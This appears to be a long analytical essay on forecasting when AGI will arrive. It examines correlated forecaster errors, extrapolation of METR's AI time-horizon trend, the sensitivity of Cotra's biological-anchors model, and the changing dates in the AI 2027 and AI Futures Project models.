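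The argument against the RAND claim assumes only that each piece of evidence should be counted once. It holds even if no one is biased. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by 2035, then sees a model release that is three times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%. Next month, forecasts from a survey, a platform and a structural model all move earlier because of that release. If she starts again from 20% and treats them as three separate confirmations, each as strong as the release, her odds become 27:4, or 87%, because she has counted the release three times.

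Researchers can sometimes tell a shared bias from a correct response to shared evidence. Spiro, for example, tested whether language models had influenced human forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. The community's forecasts had moved towards the answers that language models give, but they had also moved towards what eventually happened. Once he accounted for that, the models had no statistically significant effect, although the test was too small to rule one out.

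He could run that test because he knew how all 179 questions had turned out. Nobody can do the same for the date of AGI. The record on short-range questions makes it likely that the shift to earlier dates was mostly a correct response to real progress. An official should give the direction of the shift some weight because of that progress, not because of the number of methods whose forecasts shifted. The methods also agree much more about the direction than about the date.

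### Why disagreement doesn't show independence

About half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts. The experts could still be making the same mistake, even though their disagreement suggests they didn't copy one another.

But wide disagreement can hide a large shared error. Suppose five forecasters predict AGI in 2030, 2040, 2050, 2060 and 2070, and it arrives in 2035. On average, they were 15 years too late. Suppose also that they all lacked the same piece of information, which would have moved each forecast 15 years earlier. With it, their average would have been exactly right, and they would have disagreed just as much.

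In symbols, each forecaster's error is c + e, where c is the part everyone shares and e is her own. If the two parts are unrelated, then

r = variance of c / (variance of c + variance of e)

The spread of opinion shows how large e is, but not how large c is, because c shifts every expert's forecast by the same amount. LEAP's split therefore can't be used to estimate r. Half of the variation is disagreement among the experts, and the other half is the uncertainty they report, which doesn't measure the error they share.

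LEAP's experts disagreed widely about FrontierMath in 2025, yet most of them made the same error. Only 23% had a median forecast of a score of at least 90% by 2030, and AI scored 94% in September 2026. About three quarters of the experts had therefore set their central estimate too low, even with four more years allowed.

### What would add independent information

Another survey of the same researchers would add little. New information is more likely to come from data that current forecasters don't have. Sarma and colleagues think the most useful data on how much AI is speeding up AI research are internal company records, such as productivity figures and logs of changes to code, which outsiders can't see. They suggest that companies could share these records with regulators or a trusted group of evaluators.

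The AI Futures Project's preferred method now depends on how much AI speeds up engineers, and it would be better to measure this than to rely on engineers' impressions. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced software developers were 19% slower when they used AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time they save. If several forecasters took their estimate of the speedup from the same engineers' impressions, they would all share the error.

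People from other fields could help too. The RAND review suggests econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology. They wouldn't need to be better forecasters than the current ones, as long as they made different mistakes. Their forecasts would still need some accuracy, since random guesses are independent but useless. Dudley and Eisenberg require a new model to beat a simple extension of the latest figure before they include it in the average.

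Whoever combines the forecasts has to keep a large group that shares one method from outweighing the independent forecasts. Imagine 20 forecasters who all extend the same trend and say 2030, and four others who each use different data and say 2050. A plain average of the 24 gives 2033. If the 20 count as a single forecast, the average is 2046. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) simulated groups of this kind and found that one rule, the best choice when everyone was independent, tended to ignore the independent members once the correlated group grew large. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows that, when the clusters are independent of one another, the best method is to average within each cluster and then take a weighted average of the results.

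That doesn't make 2046 the right answer. The 20 may agree because their trend is the best evidence available, in which case it deserves more weight than any of the other four. But whoever does the averaging should decide that by examining the trend, not by counting how many people used it.

To sort forecasters into clusters, she needs to know where their numbers came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to say so, and offers model sentences such as "I just defer to Ajeya's timelines". In *Broad timelines*, one forecaster says they usually give probabilities closer to their own view, before deferring to others, "to avoid deference cascades", but admits that the view before deferring and the view after are hard to separate after so many conversations. Survey organisers could help separate them by collecting one forecast before any discussion and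 another afterwards. They could also ask each person to forecast again from a different starting assumption. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that this makes a second guess from the same person more useful, though averaging one person's guesses still helps less than asking someone else.

Asking several AI systems for a forecast takes less work than any of this, but it may add very little. When Spiro gave 568 Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the average correlation between their errors was 0.77. By the formula above, the three together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Newer models forecast much better, but being more accurate doesn't make them more independent. The research on small language models cites findings that the errors of more capable models are more correlated.

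## How far ahead can a trend in AI progress be extended?

A forecaster can reasonably extend a trend in AI test results by a year or two, and by about three if she gives a wide range of dates. Simple trends have a decent record at short range, since individual forecasters in the XPT failed to beat them. METR's time horizon is the best candidate for going further, because it has grown fairly steadily since 2019 and is measured in hours of human work, so it has no ceiling at 100%.

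### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long people take to complete the tasks in its test suite. The suite it introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest took about 30 hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain that skilled professionals usually made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few valid successes and used an expert's figure instead.

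AI models then attempt the same tasks, about six times each. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the time the task takes a person, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the values of t at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. If β is 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 8 hours and a 99% horizon of 12 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. But for work where mistakes are expensive, a 99% success rate may be closer to what an employer needs.

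An AI with a 40-hour horizon usually works for much less than 40 hours, because it finishes tasks much faster than a person would. Its chance of success also varies from one 40-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

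### From a doubling time to a date

The time horizon has grown exponentially, but the doubling time has become shorter.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend, as of 2025 | About 210 days | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | About 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | About 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | About 110 days (3.6 months) | 10 times |

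The first three figures come from Redwood Research. The last comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length is presumably the 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure.

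To extend the trend, a forecaster counts the doublings between today's horizon and a target horizon. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A horizon of one working month, about 160 hours, is 52 times as long, or 5.7 doublings away. Reaching it would take 40 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 23 months if it doubles every four.

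| Starting point | Target | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | Working month (160 hours) | September 2029 | April 2028 | January 2028 |
| About 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | Working month (160 hours) | January 2028 | July 2027 | June 2027 |
| About 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | Working year (2,000 hours) | March 2030 | October 2028 | July 2028 |

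The forecast date also depends on how many hours a writer counts in a week or month. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip started from a 12-hour horizon in early 2026 and a seven-month doubling time, and expected week-long tasks in 2028. That date follows only if a week has 168 hours, including nights and weekends, so his "week" is about as long as the working month in the table. With a 40-hour week, the same trend would have reached week-long tasks in early 2027.

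### How uncertainty in the slope widens the forecast

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error is likely to be when a forecaster extends a technological trend. They studied the costs of technologies, many of which fall exponentially. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the slope, plus a random shock with variance K². The forecaster estimates the slope by averaging the last m yearly changes, then uses it to extend the trend t years ahead.

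Her forecast can go wrong for two reasons. New shocks arrive in each of the t future years, and together they have a variance of K²t. Her estimate of the slope is also off, because it contains the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of K²/m. Carrying the slope forward multiplies that error by t, and so multiplies its variance by t². Past and future shocks are unrelated, so the two variances add up:

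variance of the error = K²(t + t²/m)

A forecaster who treats her slope as exact leaves out the second term, so her interval should be wider by a factor of √(1 + t/m). The correct interval is 41% wider than hers if she extends a trend for as long as she has observed it, and twice as wide if she extends it for three times as long.

Suppose that a forecaster estimates the recent fast trend in the time horizon from six half-yearly steps (m = 6), and that a typical shock in each half-year is half a doubling. The table gives 80% intervals. A factor of 3 means that the true horizon should be between a third of the forecast and three times it.

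| Years ahead | Steps (t) | Interval if the slope were exact | Interval with slope uncertainty | How much wider, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 2.1 | 15% |
| 3 | 6 | Factor of 3.0 | Factor of 4.7 | 41% |
| 6 | 12 | Factor of 4.7 | Factor of 14 | 73% |
| 10 | 20 | Factor of 7.3 | Factor of 63 | 108% |

These intervals apply only if she knows the size of a typical shock. If she has to estimate it from the same six steps, the variance grows by another factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), and the three-year interval widens to a factor of about 6.

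Half a doubling may also be too small. It makes the yearly shocks about a fifth as large as the yearly improvement. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks were about half as large as the improvement for transistors, and about as large as the improvement for DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data. With the ratio for transistors, the three-year interval would be a factor of about 30.

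Farmer and Lafond tested their method by using earlier data to forecast years that had already passed. They made over 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on five years of data and extending up to 20 years ahead. Some trends changed abruptly, but not often enough to make forecasting useless. The errors grew somewhat faster than the simple formula predicts, because unusually fast or slow progress in one year tended to carry over into the next. A version of the formula that allowed for this fitted well.

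Farmer and Lafond's study is the best evidence for extending technology trends a long way, but it makes the method look slightly more reliable than it is. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose costs rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop. Cost in dollars per watt also remains a meaningful measure for decades, and few AI tests do.

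### When the slope itself changes

The formula assumes a constant slope. For AI, the slope has already changed, and the effect is larger than any in the table above. After one year, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months is three times as long as one that doubles every seven months. After three years it is 29 times as long, and after five years about 270 times.

So far, forecasters who assumed the slower trend would continue have mostly underestimated progress. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. Extending the seven-month doubling time from there would have given a horizon of less than seven hours by November 2026. The actual figure was about 40 hours, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

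Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a similar mistake with much fresher data. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the longest measured horizon in January 2026 was about five hours, and that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised this to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real, with a 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and by March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If November's figure of about a working week is right, her first forecast was too low and her second may turn out too high.

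The LEAP experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in spring 2026 expected a slowdown too. Their median forecast for AI completing eight-hour tasks with 80% success was 2030. Even at seven months per doubling, the leading time horizon would have reached eight hours at that success rate in September 2027. Todd, who had also hedged between the old trend and the new one in 2025, says his forecasts improved once he stopped hedging.

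There are still reasons to expect a slowdown at some point. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put the pace at about ten times a year and predicted that it would probably fall in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. They can't keep increasing it that quickly once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their computing power. The pace was still ten times a year in November 2026, but the argument may be wrong only about the date.

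The shape of a trend so far doesn't show how long it will continue. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. But an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks almost the same as an exponential early on. METR points out that small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of where such a curve levels off.

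### Tests that run out

Most AI tests are useful for measuring a trend only for a short time. Sarma and colleagues say that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score too high to be distinguished by their scores. Now that AI has reached 94% on FrontierMath, scores on that test can't show whether progress has continued, slowed or doubled in speed.

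A benchmark can also saturate below 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved at least once by the models it had tested. Other analyses suggest that between 5% and 10% of the problems are faulty. A forecaster extending the trend therefore had to guess the highest achievable score. Some people who forecast RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, skipped this step and predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average thought possible.

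The time horizon has no maximum score, but measuring it requires tasks that are long enough. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. The 2026 suite had 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. The 95% interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

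The November update has longer tasks, which helps for now. But tasks that take weeks are expensive to build and to time, so METR will probably have to rely more on estimates of how long people would take to complete them.

Errors in those estimates matter less if they are the same for short and long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertain human times and failed human attempts. A plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. An error of 2.3 times equals only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. Errors that grow with task length are more dangerous because they could make the doubling time itself wrong. This could happen if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't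 test for.

Nguyen and Fithian found that equal steps along the time-horizon scale aren't equally hard. For AI models, tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and when they measured the models' ability directly, the results closely matched METR's chart. But they are concerned that the pattern may not continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If difficulty barely rises over another range of task lengths, the time horizon could rise sharply without much change in what AI can do.

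Cotra thinks the trend may speed up once AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks. A one-hour debugging job is hard to split up because each step depends on the one before. A month-long software project is usually a collection of smaller jobs, which is why companies give such projects to teams. A group of AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to handle projects of almost any length by dividing up the work. She doubts this will fully work, since dividing a project cleanly is itself a long and difficult task. But if it mostly works, AI could go from month-long to year-long projects almost at once, even though they are three and a half doublings apart on the chart.

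Training for the test is another problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of METR's test had only 14 tasks in one important range of lengths, so one or two extra successes noticeably raised a model's horizon. Many of those tasks were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were already training their models to do. Even without cheating, the companies' models would improve fastest on the kind of work METR measures, and the trend would overstate progress on everything else.

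### From test tasks to useful work

METR's tasks are easier for AI than most jobs because they come with complete instructions, a computer can check the answers, and they require no knowledge of a project's history. METR says a two-hour task is best thought of as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project well. AI performed substantially worse when people judged its work as a whole than when the work was checked automatically.

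METR's trial of early 2025 drew wide attention to the gap between AI's performance on tests and its usefulness in real work. Sixteen developers worked on projects they already knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They were 19% slower with AI, even though the best models at the time succeeded at about half of METR's test tasks that take people 50 minutes. Much of the gap is probably because the AI lacked the developers' knowledge of their own projects.

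That result is now out of date. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot with a different design. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI. The task also has a clear numerical score, and AI tends to do best on tasks like that.

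Current models do much worse on work without such a score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its researchers judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

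AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of AI, from which the gap can be estimated. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of at most a few hours on real research, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the 80% horizons implied by test scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He inferred the test-based horizons from an index that combines many tests, so METR didn't measure them directly. Naam also discusses the objection that some real research tasks may be impossible for anyone. If 15% of them are, an AI has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make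 its horizon look very short.

Even if Naam's ratio is right, its effect on a forecast depends on whether it stays the same. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the gap stays constant, useful work lags the test scores by 18 months at the current pace, or three years at the old one. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than would be expected from the tests. If it is widening, useful work has a slower trend, and METR's doubling time is the wrong one to extend.

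Four months of data can't establish that a trend will continue for two years. By Farmer and Lafond's formula, a two-year forecast from four months of data needs an interval 2.6 times as wide as one that ignores uncertainty in the slope. Anyone who rejects METR's seven years of data as insufficient can't consistently make a confident forecast from four months of OpenAI's data.

### How many years are defensible

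For one year ahead, the recent trend is a sensible central forecast for tasks like METR's. Forecasts based on the fast and slow doubling times differ by only a factor of three at that distance, and forecasters who assumed a return to the slower one have usually been wrong. For two or three years ahead, a forecaster should show both forecasts. If progress stays between these two rates, AI will first complete month-long software tasks with 80% success between January 2028 and September 2029. The forecaster should also include a case in which progress speeds up again. If the doubling time halved to 1.8 months, AI would complete tasks that take a working month with 50% success by March 2027.

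Three years is a reasonable limit because the fast trend is only about three years old. A longer forecast would extend the trend for more time than anyone has observed it, and the tests used to measure it will probably have been replaced by then. For useful work outside software, even three years is longer than the evidence supports, since nobody has a comparable series to extend.

Extending the trend much further gives time horizons that are hard to interpret. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, even the old seven-month doubling time implies that by November 2040 AI could do tasks that would take a person more than 300,000 working years. No such tasks exist for METR to test, and it isn't clear what it would mean for an AI to succeed at one. To get from a time horizon to a date for AGI, a forecaster has to decide what length of task would be enough, and how performance on software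 tests relates to everything else that people do.

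## How fragile are the models that compute a date?

One wrong input can move the date these models compute by about a decade. Structural models, which work out a date from assumed causes, need an estimate of how much progress would be enough, which a trend in test scores doesn't provide. Nobody has measured that amount, so modellers have to guess it, along with several other inputs. The two best-known examples of such models are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" and the models that the AI Futures Project built for *AI 2027* and afterwards.

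### How biological anchors produce a date

Forecasters compared computers with the brain long before Cotra. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the comparison to predict human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, as AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts. Cotra used the comparison to estimate how much computation it would take to *train* a human-level system, and then estimated when someone could afford it.

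Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train the AI. One group of guesses assumed that the AI would need about as much computing power as a human brain. These guesses varied with how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another guess added up all the calculations that animal brains had performed over the course of evolution, counting only nematode worms because the other animals' share was negligible. Cotra then weighted the guesses and combined them.

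She then projected that the supply of compute would grow as companies spent more on training, chips got cheaper, and better algorithms got more out of each calculation. Multiplying these three factors gives the growth in effective compute, and the forecast date is when the supply meets the need.

Scott Alexander reviewed the report in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and his figures are enough for a rough version of the sum. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10²³ calculations to train. He describes the gap to be crossed as twelve powers of ten, which puts the requirement at about 10³⁵. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, then

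years needed = 12 / log₁₀ g

Cotra's inputs implied growth of about 3.6 times a year, which gives 12/0.556, or nearly 22 years. Actual growth in the following years was 10.7 times a year, which gives just under 12 years. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

| Inputs | Raw computing power, growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Effective compute, growth per year | Date |
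|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.8 times | 1.3 times | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| Correct raw computing power only | 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 4.7 times | 2038 |
| Correct efficiency only | 2.8 times | 3.0 times | 8.4 times | 2033 |
| Correct both | 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 10.7 times | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was around 2050, later than 2042, because she expected spending growth to slow and gave some weight to much larger compute requirements. But the rough version shows that algorithmic efficiency matters, since correcting that input alone brings the date forward by nine years.

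The strange-looking guesses about brains and worms matter much less than the assumed growth rate of computation, because errors in the growth rate build up every year. If human-level AI needs ten times as much computation as Cotra thought, the date moves by less than two years, because supply grows tenfold in that time. A thousandfold error moves it by about five and a half years. Alexander finds that dropping every anchor except the most plausible one barely changes the result.

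Much of Cotra's report has held up. More computation did drive progress in AI, and her forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. She left out one source of growth in computation, which was that companies would train each model for longer.

Cotra based her efficiency figure on an image-recognition study in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew by about 68% a year. She lowered this rate to about 30%. Later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress differs by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where people have already found the simple improvements, and hard ones. Matching the 2012 model was an easy task. If Cotra had used the study's figure unchanged, the rough calculation would have given 2038. Her discount therefore accounts for about four of the nine years, and the choice of study accounts for the other five.

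Alexander is pleased that the corrected inputs give a date around 2030, which matches current forecasts. The match is weaker support than it seems, because AGI hasn't arrived and the current forecasters, who include Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, have seen the same data that went into the correction.

### Did Cotra choose a respectable answer?

Alexander treats the error as an honest mistake. A less charitable explanation is that Cotra, perhaps without noticing, settled on inputs that gave a respectable date. In 2020, "around 2050" was early enough to interest a funder and late enough that few people would laugh at it. Alexander notes that her smaller errors were all in the same direction as the large one. The discount on efficiency was also based purely on judgement.

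But she gave a sensible reason for expecting slower gains. Researchers could work directly on improving results on a narrow image test, but they couldn't do that for an AI that didn't exist yet. She also wrote that many readers would want to change this input. Someone choosing inputs to reach 2050 would hardly point out the one easiest to attack. She could also have skewed the figures for spending and chip prices, and those were nearly right.

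An honest mistake therefore seems more likely, although a small unconscious bias is hard to rule out. Modellers could reduce this doubt by fixing their inputs before they see the date. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project wrote that its members had tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, except that Eli Lifland had seen the output of a simple version of the model before setting some of his.

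Cotra also let readers change the inputs and see the effect, which should have exposed the problem but didn't expose it well enough. Her model put less than a 10% chance on dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out one reason. The model used single fixed numbers for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency when it should have used a range for each. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that an elaborate model might depend on one or two vague guesses. He worried mostly about chip prices and mentioned algorithms almost as an aside.

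### *AI 2027* and growth that speeds up

*AI 2027* came with a model that forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. A superhuman coder is roughly an AI that can do the work of a leading company's best programmers, much faster and in many copies. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated the trend in AI's time horizon. The modellers had to supply the current horizon, its doubling time, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and how much AI would speed up its own development.

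The computed date also depends on whether each doubling takes as long as the last or less time. With every other input at its median, assuming constant doubling times gave September 2028, while assuming shrinking ones gave January 2027.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that shrinking doublings largely fix the result by themselves. Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Then n doublings take

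10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

If the first doubling of the time horizon takes D months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time never exceeds 10D months, however many doublings there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite on a date that depends only on D and the 10%. The table assumes that D is five months.

| From | To | Constant doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
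|---|---|---|---|
| 1-hour tasks | 1-year tasks (2,000 hours) | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1-second tasks | 1-year tasks (2,000 hours) | 114 months | 45 months |
| Either | Tasks of any length | Never | 50 months |

An AI that can manage only one-second tasks is limited to tasks 3,600 times shorter than one that can manage an hour. If each doubling of task length takes the same amount of time, the weaker AI reaches year-long tasks almost five years after the stronger one. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, it gets there 11 months after. In that case the forecast hardly depends on how good AI is today, even though today's AI is the main evidence used to make it.

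The *AI 2027* team reasoned that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite. That seems right if a horizon means what it appears to mean. But it doesn't show that the upward bend had already begun in 2025, or how sharp it would be. A constant doubling time fitted METR's data up to March 2025 much better.

The team took the criticism well. Lifland checked titotal's article for errors before publication and had already released an updated model that June, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. More broadly, the team argued that its model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others find the flaws and build something better. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* also defended the modellers on some points, arguing that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match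 with past data.

### Five years later, with few new facts

In December 2025 the team replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which allows for slower growth in computing power and in the number of researchers. It also separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments. With median inputs, it put the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model did when each doubling took less time than the last.

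Very little of the five-year change came from events. The AI Futures Project attributed about two of those years to a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research before it can fully automate coding. The old model's makers had unknowingly assumed that improvements in software don't get harder to find. The model also had a bug in how it interpolated the speed-up between the present and the superhuman coder. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounted for about another year, as did counting the computing power that experiments use. Revised inputs accounted for the last year, including 0.6 years for slower-than-expected progress in the 80% time horizon.

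The new model still depends heavily on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. When Daniel Kokotajlo removed that assumption and left his other inputs alone, his date for the automated coder, a slightly easier milestone, moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the shorter doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030.

In August 2026 the team described "huge weaknesses" in relying on the time horizon, including the possibility that no finite horizon would be enough for an automated coder. The simplest version of its newer method, based on how much AI speeds up engineers, needs only three inputs: the speed-up today, the time it takes for the speed-up minus one to double, and the speed-up that an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's medians were 2 times, five months and 20 times. His date therefore requires the speed-up minus one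 to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings.

| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Speed-up needed | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 20 times | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 5 months | 32 times (the full model's figure) | 25 | September 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months (from Anthropic staff surveys) | 20 times | 15 | November 2027 |
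| 4 times (Anthropic staff's average estimate) | 5 months | 20 times | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 times (low end of a METR study) | 5 months | 20 times | 44 | April 2030 |

The least certain input is how much AI helps people today. The date shifts by more than two and a half years depending on whether one uses the estimates of Anthropic's employees or the bottom of METR's range. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and the employees' estimates were probably too high. The true figure is likely somewhere in between.

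Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, this speed-up and company revenue, "independently" gave nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, so the methods are less independent than that word suggests.

### Which date, and for what?

The *AI 2027* team had pushed back its prediction, but most newspaper reports of the change in January 2026 exaggerated its size. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the scenario's most likely year with a date that the new model gave for median inputs, and presented Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view.

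In the table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Published | Event | Type of estimate | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Mode (most likely year) | 2027, for the team | 2027, for the team |
| April 2025 | AGI | Median | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | Median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
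| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Median | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo's |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | More likely than not | During 2027 | During 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | 35–65% chance, across the team | Before 2028 | Before 2028 |

Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved about two and a half years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved about three and a half years later. Someone who compared the year in the title of AI 2027 with Lifland's 2035 would have reported a delay of eight years.

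The journalists weren't entirely to blame, since the team had not displayed its medians prominently. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried to show what it thought was most likely, but "we could debate" whether that meant the median or the mode. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 until early 2025, when he moved it to 2028 while the team was still working on the scenario.

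The April 2026 revision shows how much these dates depend on judgement. Kokotajlo and colleagues included new measurements and shortened their estimates of the doubling time, with Kokotajlo's falling from five and a half months to four. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four months per doubling, the shorter time horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

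The meaning of the forecasts also changed in August. The team realised that it had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some members had assumed they did not. It decided that all future dates would assume progress as fast as is technically possible. Those dates therefore leave out the effect of any regulation a government is planning.

### How the scenario compares with events

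Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the estimate to 75%, and in August the team gave a range of 70–90%. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028.

The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid 2025, below the scenario's 85%. The Chinese government has not merged the country's AI projects into one, as it does in the scenario in mid 2026.

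The grade for the time horizon depends on which curve is used. Progress was at 104% of the pace that the 2025 model implied, but only 66% of the pace in the team's published graph. The two figures differ because the graph contained an error and its curve didn't come from the model. The method of averaging also matters. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% when they averaged over categories of prediction, and 75% or 84% when they averaged over individual predictions.

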